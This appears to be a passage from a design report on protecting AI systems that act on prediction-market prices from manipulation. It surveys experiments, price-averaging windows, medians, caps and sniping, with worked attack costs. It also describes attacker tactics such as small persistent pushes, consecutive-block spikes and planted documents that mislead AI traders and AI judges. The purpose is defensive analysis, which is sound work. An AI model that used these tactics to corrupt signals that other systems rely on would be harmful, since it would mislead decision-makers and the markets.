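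The evidence is thin. Deck and colleagues ran one session per treatment, so the result rests on a single group of eight traders and four manipulators. Their undisturbed markets weren't very accurate either. In three periods of the first session, the clues implied a 1.5% chance of the event, yet the average prices were 56, 53 and 44. The later 2013 article keeps the conclusion that determined, well-funded manipulators can destroy the information in a price. The experiment supports the claim that this can happen, but it doesn't show how often it would happen in real markets.

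After the price had failed, the number of standing bids minus standing offers still helped to predict the outcome. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the bids and offers. A system could use the balance of bids and offers as a second signal, but an attacker who knew this could post misleading bids. In Oprea and colleagues' experiment, the manipulators acted mainly through bids and offers. Distrusting every price isn't a solution either, since *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* found that mere suspicion led managers to make worse decisions.

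Deck and colleagues also describe a 2010 experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz in which a robot bought early and sold late regardless of price. In one setting, it raised the average price without significantly changing the final price. A system that averages prices over a window could therefore use an inflated price even if the final price has been corrected.

### How much money a large trader needs

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, from January 2026, simulates a betting market on an election and varies the attacker's wealth. One hundred bettors receive noisy signals about the election. A single large trader, or "whale", always values the contract at 0.10 more than its expected true value. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market, or 67 times the average bettor's budget, to cause a meaningful error.

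The paper also derives a formula for the error. Each bettor's order is proportional to their budget and to the gap between their valuation and the price. The price stops moving when the orders to buy and sell balance, which happens when

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's misvaluation

With 40% of the money and a misvaluation of 10 points, the error is 4 points. An attacker could choose a larger misvaluation. If the true chance of a strike is 40%, the wholesaler could trade as though a strike were certain, a misvaluation of 60 points. By the same formula, the wholesaler would then need only a sixth of the money in the market to move the price to 50 cents. The 40% figure comes from one simulated whale, so a designer shouldn't treat it as a general safety limit.

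A distortion faded more slowly when the other bettors were slow to revise their estimates. Low or moderate levels of copying the market price made little difference to recovery, but when bettors relied entirely on the price, recovery slowed and the price began to swing back and forth. The simulation measures time in abstract steps, so these results don't translate into minutes or days. The formula implies that the error persists for as long as the whale keeps the same share of the money and the same valuation.

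Well-informed bettors profited from the whale, as expected from Hanson's argument. But the simulation has a fixed set of bettors, so the profit can't attract new money or research. The gain in accuracy in Hanson and Oprea's model comes from that new money and research, so leaving them out may make markets look easier to manipulate than they are. On the other hand, the simulated bettors keep receiving fresh signals of the truth without having to look for them, which makes correction easier than it would be on an obscure question.

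### AI programs as counter-traders

In 2026, AI forecasting systems became about as accurate as leading human forecasters. This is evidence that programs can estimate probabilities well, but not that they will trade against a manipulator or win if they do.

Trading programs may correct distorted prices faster because they can check prices more cheaply. If a program can investigate a price for $1 instead of $50, the smallest distortion worth correcting in the b = 1,000 market falls from about 16 points to just over 2. Programs can also watch thousands of small markets at night, when few people are trading. It is reasonable to expect faster correction, but this is still conjecture. Even if programs do correct prices faster, a price within a point or two of a threshold would have little protection.

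The main worry is that many AI traders may make the same mistake. Suppose 100 traders each have a typical error of 10 points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 1 point. If the correlation between any two traders' errors is 0.5, the average is off by about 7 points, and adding more traders barely reduces that error. Programs that share an underlying model or read the same news may well have correlated errors. The simulation supports this concern indirectly. Its price stayed close to the truth in most settings, but not when all the bettors misjudged the election in the same direction.

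An attacker could exploit this without trading much. Chen and colleagues fear that planted documents could fool an AI judge at settlement, and such documents could also mislead AI traders before then. A false report of a strike vote might persuade most of them to buy, and the wholesaler would then pay for one document instead of 10,000 contracts. Like the simulated bettors who copied the market, programs that treat the current price as strong evidence could also reinforce a push.

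It is not yet clear how serious these problems are, but researchers could test them by repeating Deck and colleagues' experiment with AI traders. One group would have eight copies of the same model, and another would have eight models from different developers with separate sources of information. If the mixed group corrected the price much better, a designer would have a reason to pay for variety among counter-traders as well as for liquidity.

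## Checking against real markets: field experiments and known attempts

Traders in the laboratory markets had nothing to do but trade, whereas real markets can stay open for months and have no visitors on some days. The largest field experiment on how quickly prices recover found that in small markets, much of a distortion remained two months later. Many economists had expected a quick recovery despite these conditions.

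### Random pushes on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran their main experiment on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024, when the site had about 10,000 active users. Every market asked a yes-or-no question, and about one in eight concerned artificial intelligence. In each market, they randomly chose to buy "yes" shares until the price rose five points, buy "no" shares until it fell five points, or do nothing. They traded at most once per market. They then recorded the price every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

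The experiment excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, markets less than a week old and markets due to close within 30 days. Its spending limit of about $2 per market also ruled out the deepest markets, so the results come from markets that were cheap to move.

The direction of each push was random, so the pushes contained no information about the events. Any lasting difference between the markets pushed up and those pushed down is an error that the experimenters introduced. That difference started at ten points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.9 after 60 days in the markets that were still open. Of a typical five-point push, about 3.7 points remained after a week and 2.9 after two months. The two-month figure is the least certain (95% confidence interval about 1.8 to 4.0 points), because two months of news had also moved the prices.

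Prices moved back by a quarter of the original push in the first week, but by only another 6% of it over the next three weeks.

Slow correction also makes an attack cheaper. In a logarithmic market with b = 1,000, pushing the price from 0.50 to 0.55 costs $105 up front, and the attacker expects to lose $5 by holding the shares until they settle. If the price has fallen only to 0.5375 after a week, the attacker can sell all the shares back for about $103, having distorted a week of prices for about $2.50 before fees.

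### Which markets recovered faster

Rasooly and Rozzi split their sample by several features they recorded before trading. The table shows how much of the original ten-point difference remained after a week.

| Feature | Markets with the feature, or at or above the median | Other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 49% | 81% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 53% | 77% |
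| Number of traders | 67% | 83% |
| Number of comments | 69% | 84% |
| Total trading volume | 69% | 81% |

Recent trading made the largest difference to whether a manipulated price lasted. Manifold's automated market maker leaves the price where the last trader put it, so a manipulated price can last simply because nobody else trades. Total volume was a weaker predictor, perhaps because a market that was once heavily traded can become inactive.

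Metaculus is a forecasting site where people publish probabilities without buying anything. A Manifold trader who finds the same question there can compare its forecast with the market price instead of guessing whether the last buyer knew something.

These comparisons are less firm than the main result. Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and only about 9% of the markets had a counterpart on Metaculus. The features also weren't randomly assigned to markets. Questions that appear on both sites may attract better-informed people, who would correct the price anyway.

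None of the groups recovered fully. In the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), 63% of the difference remained after a week. In the quarter with the highest volume, 54% remained.

### The same test with redeemable money

In the main experiment, traders could give their winnings to charity but couldn't cash them in. Manifold later opened markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 of them between December 2024 and February 2025. This time they pushed each price up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72.

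The initial eight-point difference fell to 5.9 points after one day and 4.6 after six, so 58% of it remained. The difference shrank faster than in the main experiment, but the six-day figure has a margin of error of nearly three points either way. The dollar markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, prices recovered by 43% in the dollar markets and 51% in the charity markets, so real money made no clear difference once activity was similar. Manifold announced the end of the dollar markets on 13 February 2025, which cut the data collection short.

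### Why a small push can last

In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders might leave part of a distortion in place for two reasons. The first is that betting is risky, so traders stop before the price has fully recovered. In simulations with 11 traders who ignored the market price when forming their opinions, only 40% of a five-point push disappeared. With 61 traders, 82% disappeared because the group had more money to bet.

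The second reason is that traders learn from prices. Suppose each trader's belief is a weighted average,

belief = λ × market price + (1 − λ) × own estimate

where λ runs from 0 for someone who ignores the price to 1 for someone who accepts it completely. In the 11-trader simulation, the share of the push that disappeared fell from 40% at λ = 0 to 16% at λ = 0.8 and to nothing at λ = 1. A trader who fully trusts the price has no reason to bet against it.

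Rasooly and Rozzi suggest an explanation for their result: a five-point push may be small enough to leave a believable price. Someone who sees a contract move from 45 to 50 cents may assume that the buyer had a reason. A jump from 45 to 95 cents is harder to believe and more likely to send people looking for news. Rasooly and Rozzi expect very large pushes to fade more completely, but they couldn't test this because every push in the main experiment was the same size.

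If they are right, small pushes have two advantages for an attacker, since the expected loss also falls with the square of the distance.

Rasooly and Rozzi think their experiment probably understates the danger. Their purchases all moved the price by the same amount, which might have looked suspicious, and they never went back to buy more. A real attacker could buy repeatedly, vary the amounts or post comments arguing for the false price.

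### Earlier tests in which prices recovered

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, reported a field experiment with the opposite result. He placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses at racetracks, cancelled them before the race, and compared the odds with those of similar horses. The bets visibly moved the odds. But according to Rasooly and Rozzi, who compare the two experiments, Camerer cancelled after about 12 minutes, and the effect was gone within about 20 minutes.

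The two experiments measured different things because Camerer cancelled his bets, while Rasooly and Rozzi left their money in the market. At a racetrack, the odds on a horse depend on its share of the money in a common pool, so cancelling a bet removes its direct effect on the odds, whatever anyone else does. If all the other bettors had ignored both experiments, Camerer would have found no lasting effect and Rasooly and Rozzi would have found a permanent one.

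Camerer's experiment in effect tested whether other people would follow a false signal. The bets tended to attract slightly more money to the same horse, but the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An earlier working paper with the same title, Camerer (1996), concluded that bettors had not mistakenly read information into the bets. The published article more cautiously suggests that some bettors did and others didn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. With a more trusting crowd, the reactions might not cancel out.

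The racetrack result is little reassurance to the designer of an AI system that reads the odds at a known moment, because the odds were wrong for about 12 minutes and the temporary bets cost nothing.

Rhode and Strumpf (2004), in *Historical presidential betting markets*, studied the large markets on US presidential elections that operated between 1868 and 1940. These markets forecast elections remarkably well before scientific polling existed, and were fairly efficient despite attempts to manipulate the odds. Rhode and Strumpf later found that attacks on political markets moved prices at first, but that prices quickly returned close to their earlier levels.

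During the 2000 presidential election, they also ran an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange that the University of Iowa runs for research. Their random purchases made up about 2% of trading volume, and the price changes again soon disappeared.

Rasooly and Rozzi raise two objections to this evidence. In the historical cases, nobody knows what the price would have been without the attack, so a lasting distortion could go unnoticed. The Iowa experiment solved that problem by randomizing its trades, but it included only 15 bets on two related markets. If Iowa prices were as variable as Manifold's, a 30-day comparison based on 15 bets would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, too wide to detect the seven-point difference that Rasooly and Rozzi found after a month.

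Small samples probably don't explain the whole disagreement, because the Iowa prices visibly moved back. A presidential election has many interested traders, frequent polls and other places to bet. The Manifold prices recovered fastest under those conditions, so the two sets of results may differ because they come from different kinds of market.

Limits on bet size also matter. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* points out that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges that limited each trader to a few thousand dollars per market. On PredictIt, another political exchange, the limit was $3,500 as of 2025. An attacker with $1 million would have needed hundreds of accounts to bet it all on one market there. We can therefore learn little from such exchanges about markets where one person can bet millions.

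### Large bets on presidential elections

In 2012, a trader on the now-defunct exchange Intrade bet heavily on Mitt Romney, who lost the presidential election to Barack Obama. *Why prediction markets are bad at predicting who'll be president* (Piper, 2020) describes this as successful manipulation by someone who spent millions of dollars to inflate Romney's odds. Rasooly and Rozzi, citing a study of the trades by the economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi, call it an "apparent" attempt. Their caution is justified, because an honest but mistaken Romney supporter would also have lost heavily. As with the older cases, nobody can observe what Romney's price would have been without the purchases.

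The motive is clearer in a case from 2024. Some traders held a stake in a contract that paid according to the price in another election market, and they tried to win by moving that price. Naked Capitalism's *A failed attempt at market manipulation* (2024) reports that they wagered millions of dollars in that market and failed, but lost only a few thousand because they could recover most of the money. Like that contract, an AI system that acts on a market price gives people a reason to move the price that has nothing to do with the event being predicted.

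The best-known large position of 2024 looks much less like manipulation. A French trader used four Polymarket accounts to bet $45 million that Donald Trump would win. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the trader bought in many small transactions, probably to keep the price from rising too quickly. A manipulator who wants to raise the price has no reason to slow its rise. CoinDesk's report on the dispute quotes the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine as saying that "this does not look like market manipulation".

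The candidates were level on Polymarket at the start of October, and Trump had risen to 60.1% by 18 October, according to Fortune (2024). But CoinDesk (2024) listed similar figures for him on other platforms three days later: 58% on Kalshi, 55% on Betfair and 60% on Bovada. Trump was also gaining in the polls. The French trader's purchases can't explain the whole ten-point rise unless they also moved prices on the other platforms.

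That is possible, since traders who see a higher price on Polymarket may buy on Kalshi until the prices match. Similar prices are therefore weaker evidence against manipulation than they seem. Axios' *What's behind Trump's big lead in prediction markets* (2024) gives a better reason to doubt manipulation. The larger foreign sportsbooks, which a single big bet doesn't easily move, also agreed with the prediction markets. Even if the French trader caused the whole rise, it cost about $4.5 million per point.

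After the election, Fortune (2024) put the trader's profit at about $40 million across two markets. One win doesn't prove the earlier price was too low, because a bet on a fair coin also wins half the time. But if the trader did know more than others in the market, moving the price had no expected cost.

A trader's motive matters less to the designer of an AI system than to a regulator. A sincere bettor with $45 million can give their own opinion a large weight in the price, and the system will act on that price just as it would after an attack. Motive still affects how often this happens, because a manipulator will trade just before the system reads the price.

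### Thin political markets in 2026

Presidential elections are the most heavily traded political questions. Most political markets are far smaller, and news reports in August 2026 warned that a few hundred dollars could create an apparent favourite in them. One of these reports, from the Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026), drew on Bloomberg's reporting. This warning combines two separate findings.

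The first concerns a Kalshi market on the next Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which a CNN presenter had cited on air. Its trading volume was only $16,000. Order books in markets of similar size suggested that a few hundred dollars could shift the odds by ten points, which would change the favourite only in a close race.

The second finding comes from an actual purchase, which cost much more. After Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, entered the 2026 race for governor of California, one Polymarket account spent more than $44,000 on contracts that paid if he won. The price rose to 96%, although polls gave him about 4% of the vote. Other traders bet against him and the price gradually fell, but by then news outlets and influencers had reported a surge of support.

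The 96% price was plainly wrong, though the gap between 4% and 96% exaggerates the error somewhat because a share of the vote isn't a chance of winning. San José Spotlight, a local news site, also reported that Mahan was below 5% in three polls and had odds of 13% in a much larger market on Kalshi. The buyer's motive is unknown. The fall in the price fits Rasooly and Rozzi's suggestion that an implausible push doesn't last, but an AI system that read the price at its peak would have treated Mahan as the near-certain winner.

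The most direct evidence for the claim about small sums is the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), a briefing on markets for that year's congressional elections. The group examined 7,466 markets on Kalshi, Polymarket and Polymarket's separate US exchange, with data up to 10 August. On Polymarket, 87% of the markets had less than $10,000 of trading. In 69% of small markets with a current order book, $100 could move the price by five cents or more.

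The two estimates agree. Near a price of 0.50, a market that moves five cents for $100 is about as deep as a logarithmic market with b = 950. Moving that market ten cents would take about $210, which matches the "few hundred dollars" in the news reports. The expected loss on the five-cent push would be about $5.

These figures come from three months before the election, and trading usually grows as an election approaches. At the same stage of the 2024 campaign, only 8% of the eventual volume had been traded. If volume grew by the same factor in 2026, and depth followed the pattern that Dubach found across Polymarket markets, the $100 would rise to about $280 by the end of the campaign, so moving the markets would cost more but still be cheap.

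None of these reports measured how long such a push would last. An order book shows the immediate effect of a purchase, but not who would respond. The closest comparison may be Manifold, where the average market in the main experiment had 27 traders. On Polymarket, 80% of the congressional markets had 100 or fewer wallets, and some people use more than one wallet.

A few large traders could still correct many of these prices. The ten busiest wallets accounted for 17% of Polymarket's congressional volume and traded in 91% of the races. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective can't tell whether the wallets belong to skilled forecasters, wealthy gamblers or bots. If they are the main ones trading against manipulators, hundreds of markets depend on the same few traders, and all of those markets may become easier to manipulate if those traders stop.

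### How long to assume a push will last

In a major election market with frequent polls and many active traders, the evidence suggests that other traders will quickly undo most of a modest push to the price. No study gives a reliable figure in hours, so a designer shouldn't count on the price being corrected before any particular reading. In a small market with no recent trades, it is safer to assume that nearly all of the push will remain a week later.

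The Manifold results allow a rough estimate for the cases in between. If a share s of a push remains when the AI system reads the price, an attacker who needs a distortion of d points must push the price by d/s. Because the expected loss grows with the square of the push, correction multiplies the cost of the attack by about 1/s². The table applies this to an attacker who wants a five-point distortion to remain after a week, in a logarithmic market with b = 1,000 and a true chance of 0.50. Without correction, the expected loss would be $5.

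| Market | Share left after a week | Push needed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trading in the previous 24 hours | 81% | 6.2 points | $8 |
| Average market in the main experiment | 75% | 6.7 points | $9 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 53% | 9.4 points | $18 |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 49% | 10.2 points | $21 |

The calculation assumes that a ten-point push would fade by the same proportion as a five-point push, but larger pushes may fade faster. It also assumes an automated market maker. In an order book, the price could recover more quickly because traders can move it back by posting new offers, without trading first.

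An attacker can reduce the cost by buying a little at a time. In the market with some recent trading, the attacker could push the price up five points and then buy just enough each day to keep it there. If other traders kept correcting the price at the same rate, the attacker's expected loss for the week would be about $12 instead of $21, and the price would be wrong by five points all week.

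## Choosing an averaging window

An AI system that reads a price at one instant can act on a distortion that lasts only seconds. The usual remedy is a time-weighted average price (TWAP), which weights each price by how long it lasted. If a contract trades at 0.50 for 45 minutes and at 0.54 for 15, its 60-minute average is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.54 = 0.51.

Park, Bastani and Kim (2022), in *ACon²*, describe how blockchain exchanges calculate this without storing every price. The exchange keeps a running total, C, and keeps adding each price multiplied by the time it lasted. The average between times t₀ and t₁ is then

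(C₁ − C₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

### A gentle push or a brief spike

A price push moves the average by the size of the push times the fraction of the window it lasts. An attacker can lift a 60-minute average from 0.50 to 0.52 by holding the price at 0.52 for the whole hour, or by holding it near 1.00 for about 2.4 minutes. The shorter push adds 0.50 × 2.4/60 = 0.02 to the average.

The gentle push costs far less than the spike. In a logarithmic market with b = 1,000 and a true chance of 0.50, the push to 0.52 takes $41 up front and has an expected loss of $0.80. A spike to 0.99 takes $3,912 and has an expected loss of about $1,600. If other traders keep correcting the gentle push, the attacker loses another $0.80 each time. They would have to correct it about 2,000 times in the hour, or once every 1.8 seconds, before the spike became cheaper.

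The comparison can reverse for a token, whose price has no ceiling. ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022) gives the example of a token worth 1 and an attacker who wants its average price to be 2 over 100 blocks, the batches of transactions that a blockchain processes together. If other traders restore the price after every block, the attacker can push it to 2 in all 100 blocks or to 101 in just one.

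Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, give a formula that puts figures on this choice. In a constant-product pool that holds y dollars alongside the token, an attacker who multiplies a fair price by r loses

y × (√r + 1/√r − 2)

With $10,000 in the pool, an attacker loses $1,213 on each doubling, or about $121,300 on a hundred of them, compared with about $81,500 on a single spike. Repeated pushes are cheaper for a smaller target: raising the average by 20% costs about $8,300 with repeated pushes and $28,000 with one spike. *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) introduced the single-block spike as the cheaper attack, but by this formula it is cheaper only for large distortions.

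### A window needs counter-traders

Suppose an AI system acts when the 60-minute average reaches 0.60, and an attacker makes the same ten-point push from 0.50 to 0.60. If nobody else trades during the hour, the attacker still needs $223 up front and still has an expected loss of $20, or loses only the trading fees by selling everything back at the end. The window only ties up the attacker's money for an hour and exposes it to the risk that someone will correct the price.

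If a counter-trader brings the price back to 0.50 every ten minutes, the attacker must push it six times in a one-hour window. The outlay rises to about $1,340 and the expected loss to about $122. A two-hour window would double both figures. If nobody responds to the attacker's trades, the expected loss would stay at $20 even with a week-long window.

Real corrections are often partial. If other traders pull the price back at a steady rate, and a share s of an untouched push would remain at the end of the window, an attacker who keeps topping up a small push near 0.50 has

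expected loss ≈ L × (1 + 2 × ln(1/s))

where L is the expected loss on a single push. The 2 appears because the attacker overpays by the full distortion on every share bought to hold the price, but by only half of it, on average, on the shares bought to get there. In the average market of Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment, where s was about 0.75 after a week, a seven-day window would raise a $20 loss to only about $32.

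The members of Kleros, a blockchain-based arbitration service, argued over this point. Kleros had adopted a futarchy test that compared its token's average price in two markets, one conditional on a proposal passing and the other on its failing. The average covered the last 24 hours of voting. *KIP-84* proposed extending this to seven days, and its supporters later changed that to five. They had noticed that the conditional prices implied a pending proposal would fail the test, while another market gave it a better than 70% chance of passing. Traders apparently expected the prices to flip before voting ended, and the supporters thought fear of last-day manipulation might explain this.

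One member objected that a longer window would change nothing, because with so little trading anyone with enough capital could hold the price for a day or a week. A supporter replied that an attacker who inflates the "pass" price for five days gives opponents five days to sell at that price, and must buy from everyone who does. Both arguments fit the arithmetic above, and which one is right depends on whether opponents own tokens, notice the price and are willing to sell. The test required at least $100,000 of liquidity, which makes the first push expensive but doesn't guarantee that anyone will trade against it. People had traded $46,000 in the market at that point, but a designer can't infer from that total how fast anyone would respond.

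### Attackers who can keep others out

Whoever assembles a block on a blockchain decides which trades go into it and in what order. Ethereum assigns this job to validators, who put up money as a stake. Since a 2022 redesign called the Merge, validators have known their turns several minutes ahead. A validator with two blocks in a row can move a price at the end of the first and reverse the trade at the start of the second, before anyone else can respond. The false price still counts toward the average for the 12 seconds between the blocks, and the attacker pays little more than the trading fees.

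In the b = 1,000 market, pushing the price to 0.99 for one block takes $3,912. The attacker gets back all but about $78 of this if the fee is 1% per trade. The spike raises an hourly average by less than 0.2 points, but a 60-second average by almost ten. In a security audit finding titled *TWAP interval too short*, Zellic criticised a project for using a 60-second window, which covers only four or five blocks.

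ChainSecurity calculated in August 2022 that someone with 0.15% of the total stake, then about $35 million, would get two blocks in a row every 62 days on average. Mackinga and colleagues found that colluding with a block producer made manipulation "orders of magnitude cheaper" than earlier methods. The threat led the lending service Euler to move several markets from averages to prices supplied by Chainlink, which collects them from outside sources, according to *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

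Lower cost doesn't mean such attacks are common. *Galaxy Era* (2025) reports signs of profit-taking across several blocks soon after the Merge, but the data were still exploratory. It also warns that a proposed scheme for selling block-building rights in advance would let people deliberately buy rights to consecutive blocks.

### What a longer window costs

An average reacts late to real news as well as to attacks. If a strike vote moves the port-strike contract from 0.40 to 0.60, a 60-minute average takes half an hour to reach the shop's threshold of 0.50. A five-day average takes two and a half days, by which time the strike may have begun.

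0xMacro's *MakerDAO 1 TWAP Lag and Arbitrage Loss* measured this delay for MKR, a cryptocurrency token. A one-hour average overvalued MKR by 0.5% on average and by 10% in the worst case, compared with the current price. The worst case matters most to a system that people can trade with, because they can choose to trade when its price is most out of date.

A designer therefore has to compare how long other traders need to correct a false price with how long the system can wait for true information. If an AI agent must respond to a server failure within five minutes and corrections usually take a day, no window will both protect the agent and keep it up to date, so it needs a deeper market or a different signal. Park and colleagues attribute the 2022 attack on Inverse Finance, another lending service, to a window that was too short. But OWASP's *SCWE-113*, security guidance updated in February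 2026, recommends only a "sufficiently long" window and gives no single number of minutes for all markets.

### Geometric means, medians and caps

A geometric mean averages the logarithms of prices, so one enormous price raises it much less than it would raise an ordinary average. Uniswap, a large blockchain exchange, used a geometric mean in the third version of its software. *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake* (Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister, 2022) gives the cost of raising a 30-minute geometric mean by 20%. An attacker who controlled the price for only one of the 150 blocks would have to multiply it by more than 700 billion, which would have taken about $710 billion in one of Uniswap's main pools. Holding the price for two blocks reduced the requirement to $978 million, and each further block reduced it again. A validator with 1% of the stake could expect to get the three consecutive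 blocks needed about once every five months, and one with 10% about 181 times a month.

Compared with an ordinary average, a geometric mean makes a probability harder to push up but easier to push down. To lift a 60-minute average from 0.50 to 0.52, an attacker must hold the price at 0.99 for 3.4 minutes with a geometric mean, compared with 2.4 minutes with an ordinary average. To lower it to 0.48, the attacker must hold the price at 0.01 for only 38 seconds, compared with 2.4 minutes. This happens because a geometric mean averages logarithms, which reduces the effect of very high prices and increases the effect of very low ones. A designer worried about manipulation in both directions should not copy Uniswap's use of a geometric mean.

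A time-weighted median is the price that the market stayed below for half of the window and above for the other half. An attacker can't move it far without holding the price for more than half of the window. But it is weaker than a mean against a patient attacker. If the market corrects the price every ten minutes, an attacker who wants a 60-minute median of 0.60 needs four pushes and expects to lose $82, compared with six pushes and $122 for a mean.

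Medians are expensive to compute on a blockchain because the program must store many past prices. *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by updating an estimate of the median, and combines estimates from two window lengths to reduce the delay in following price changes. In tests on 4.13 million prices from token exchanges, the method had a 15.3% smaller error than a time-weighted mean and 49.3% less delay. Token exchanges have many professional traders who correct mispricing, so the improvement may not carry over to a forecasting market with little trading.

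A designer can also limit how fast the recorded price may move, whatever happens in the market. Adams and colleagues suggested capping each update at about 2.5 times the previous price. An attacker would then have to sustain the manipulation for at least 30 blocks to move Uniswap's 30-minute average by 20%. Logos' *On-Chain TWAP Oracle*, a specification for a newer exchange, requires such a cap because markets are expected to be thin at launch. But a cap of 2.5 times doesn't protect a contract priced at 0.50, which can only double, so a prediction market needs a cap in points, such as one point per minute.

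Weighting prices by trading volume instead of time is a poor alternative. *Proposal clob to amm*, a document from the futarchy project MetaDAO, points out that traders can manipulate a volume-weighted average by trading with themselves.

### MetaDAO's averaging rule

MetaDAO runs futarchy markets on the Solana blockchain for itself and other organisations. Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* (2024) describes the mechanism. Each proposal has a "pass" market and a "fail" market in the organisation's token, both run by constant-product market makers. If the average pass price exceeds the average fail price by a set margin, the program carries out the proposal.

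MetaDAO previously used order books, where someone with a single token could shift the midpoint price, according to *proposal clob to amm*. Users could also choose when to update a market's average, and preventing this with constant updates would have been fairly expensive.

According to Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview*, trading lasts three days by default, and the proposer must supply a minimum amount of liquidity. It also gives a limit on how far the price that enters the average can move. The limit is a fixed dollar amount per minute, and the recommended amount is 1% to 5% of the current price. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* gives the passing margin as 3%. These figures date from about 2024, and Alea Research notes that each organisation largely sets its own.

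If both tokens trade at $100, an attacker must raise the three-day pass average to $103. Without a cap, the attacker could do this by holding the price at about $1,400 for the last ten minutes. With a cap of $1 a minute, the attacker must start 161 minutes before the end and keep the market price at or above a recorded price that climbs to $261. With a cap of $5 a minute, at the loose end of the recommended range, the attacker needs only the last 72 minutes, which gives other traders less than half as long to respond.

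The cap doesn't help against an attacker who starts early. Delphi Digital criticises the rule for counting the first day as much as the last, although most people pay attention only near the end. Holding the pass price at $109 instead of $100 throughout a quiet first day adds $3 to the three-day average, and the $3 stays in the average even if other traders later bring the price back to $100. To cancel it, they would have to push the price below its fair value and accept a loss. Kleros' members shortened their proposed window from seven days to five, leaving out the first two, because someone could open the market at an absurdly high price.

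Neodyme also found that MetaDAO's program kept adding to the average after the trading period ended, until someone finalised the proposal. A large price move during this delay could reverse the result. If the pass average stood at $102.90 after three days, one more hour at a recorded price of about $110 would lift it to $103. Neodyme rated the problem as low severity and recommended that the program stop counting at the deadline. MetaDAO accepted the risk and did not fix it at the time. Any user could end the delay by finalising the proposal, but this again depended on someone watching.

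### Averaging over several markets

When several markets trade the same thing, a system can combine their prices as well as averaging over time. Müller and colleagues compare a weighted mean with a weighted median and ask which weights would force an attacker to lose the most. The weighted median is the price at which the markets' combined weight, counted from the lowest price up, first reaches half of the total.

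The table applies their formulas to five constant-product pools for one token, two with $485,000 each and three with $10,000 each. It shows the loss from the cheapest attack if nobody trades between the pools. Liquidity weights are proportional to the dollars in each pool.

| Rule for combining prices | 2% increase | Doubling | Tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, liquidity weights | $98 | $79,000 | $280,000 |
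| Median, liquidity weights | $50 | $61,000 | $747,000 |
| Median, equal weights | $3 | $3,600 | $44,000 |

Equal weights are a bad choice because an attacker can control the median by moving the three shallow pools. Müller and colleagues prove that liquidity weights are the best weights for a median, for a distortion of any size. With liquidity weights, the attacker must move pools that hold at least half of the money.

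For a mean, no one set of weights is best at every distortion, and liquidity weights are provably best only when the distortion is very small. In that case the mean is also harder to manipulate than the median, because every pool contributes to it. But once an attacker has pushed a pool beyond three times its fair price, each further increase costs less than the one before. The attacker then saves money by concentrating on one shallow pool and pushing its price to an extreme, just as a single spike could be the cheapest way to double a token's average over time. A designer who ignored the three shallow pools would raise the cost of doubling the mean from $79,000 to about $118,000.

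The choice matters less if traders quickly buy in the cheaper pool and sell in the more expensive one. With perfect trading between pools, all five prices move together, and an attacker must pay to move the whole $1 million however the system combines the prices. Doubling the price would then cost about $121,000. In practice, trading fees make some price gaps unprofitable to close, so most systems fall somewhere between the two cases.

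The warning about means applies to tokens, including those in MetaDAO's markets, but not to contracts that pay $1. Under both the logarithmic and the constant-product rule, each further point of distortion in such a contract costs more than the last, up to the $1 ceiling. An attacker therefore gains nothing by concentrating on one market, and a liquidity-weighted mean is the better choice for probabilities if trading is the only threat. If a software fault or settlement dispute might make one source fail altogether, a median is safer. Müller and colleagues also suggest medians where some pools may be faulty.

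Liquidity weights also create a risk that the formulas don't account for. The formulas treat the attacker's loss as money that goes to someone else, but an attacker who supplies most of a pool's liquidity gets most of that loss back, and the deposit also increases the pool's weight in the result. A designer can reduce this risk by fixing the list of markets in advance and counting only liquidity that independent parties have committed for the whole window.

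## Closing the window: late trades and how to keep them from deciding the result

An attacker who trades just before the trading window closes leaves other traders no time to respond. This is called sniping. In the logarithmic market with b = 1,000, keeping the price shifted by ten points for an hour while other traders regularly correct it costs an attacker about $122. If the AI system reads only the closing price, a single purchase in the final second achieves the same shift for $20.

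An attacker who waits also learns how far the price must move to change the decision. Suppose a system makes many decisions with a threshold of 0.50, and closing prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60. An attacker who wants the system to act, and trades only when the price is less than two points below the threshold, can flip one decision in ten at an average expected loss of about 27 cents per flip. Someone who needs one particular decision can't choose among them this way and may have to pay the full $20.

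### Trading an asset to change what a bet on it pays

The best evidence on late trading comes from bets on financial prices. In a cash-settled futures contract, two parties agree on a price for a later date, and on that date the loser pays the difference between the agreed price and the market price. Kumar and Seppi (1990; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 1992) used a model to show that a trader without inside information can profit by buying futures and then buying the asset itself shortly before settlement, which raises the price that determines the payout.

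For example, a trader with futures on 1,000 ounces of a metal buys 100 ounces in the last minutes and raises the price by $2 an ounce. If the trader overpays by an average of $1 an ounce, they lose $100 on the purchase and gain $2,000 on the futures.

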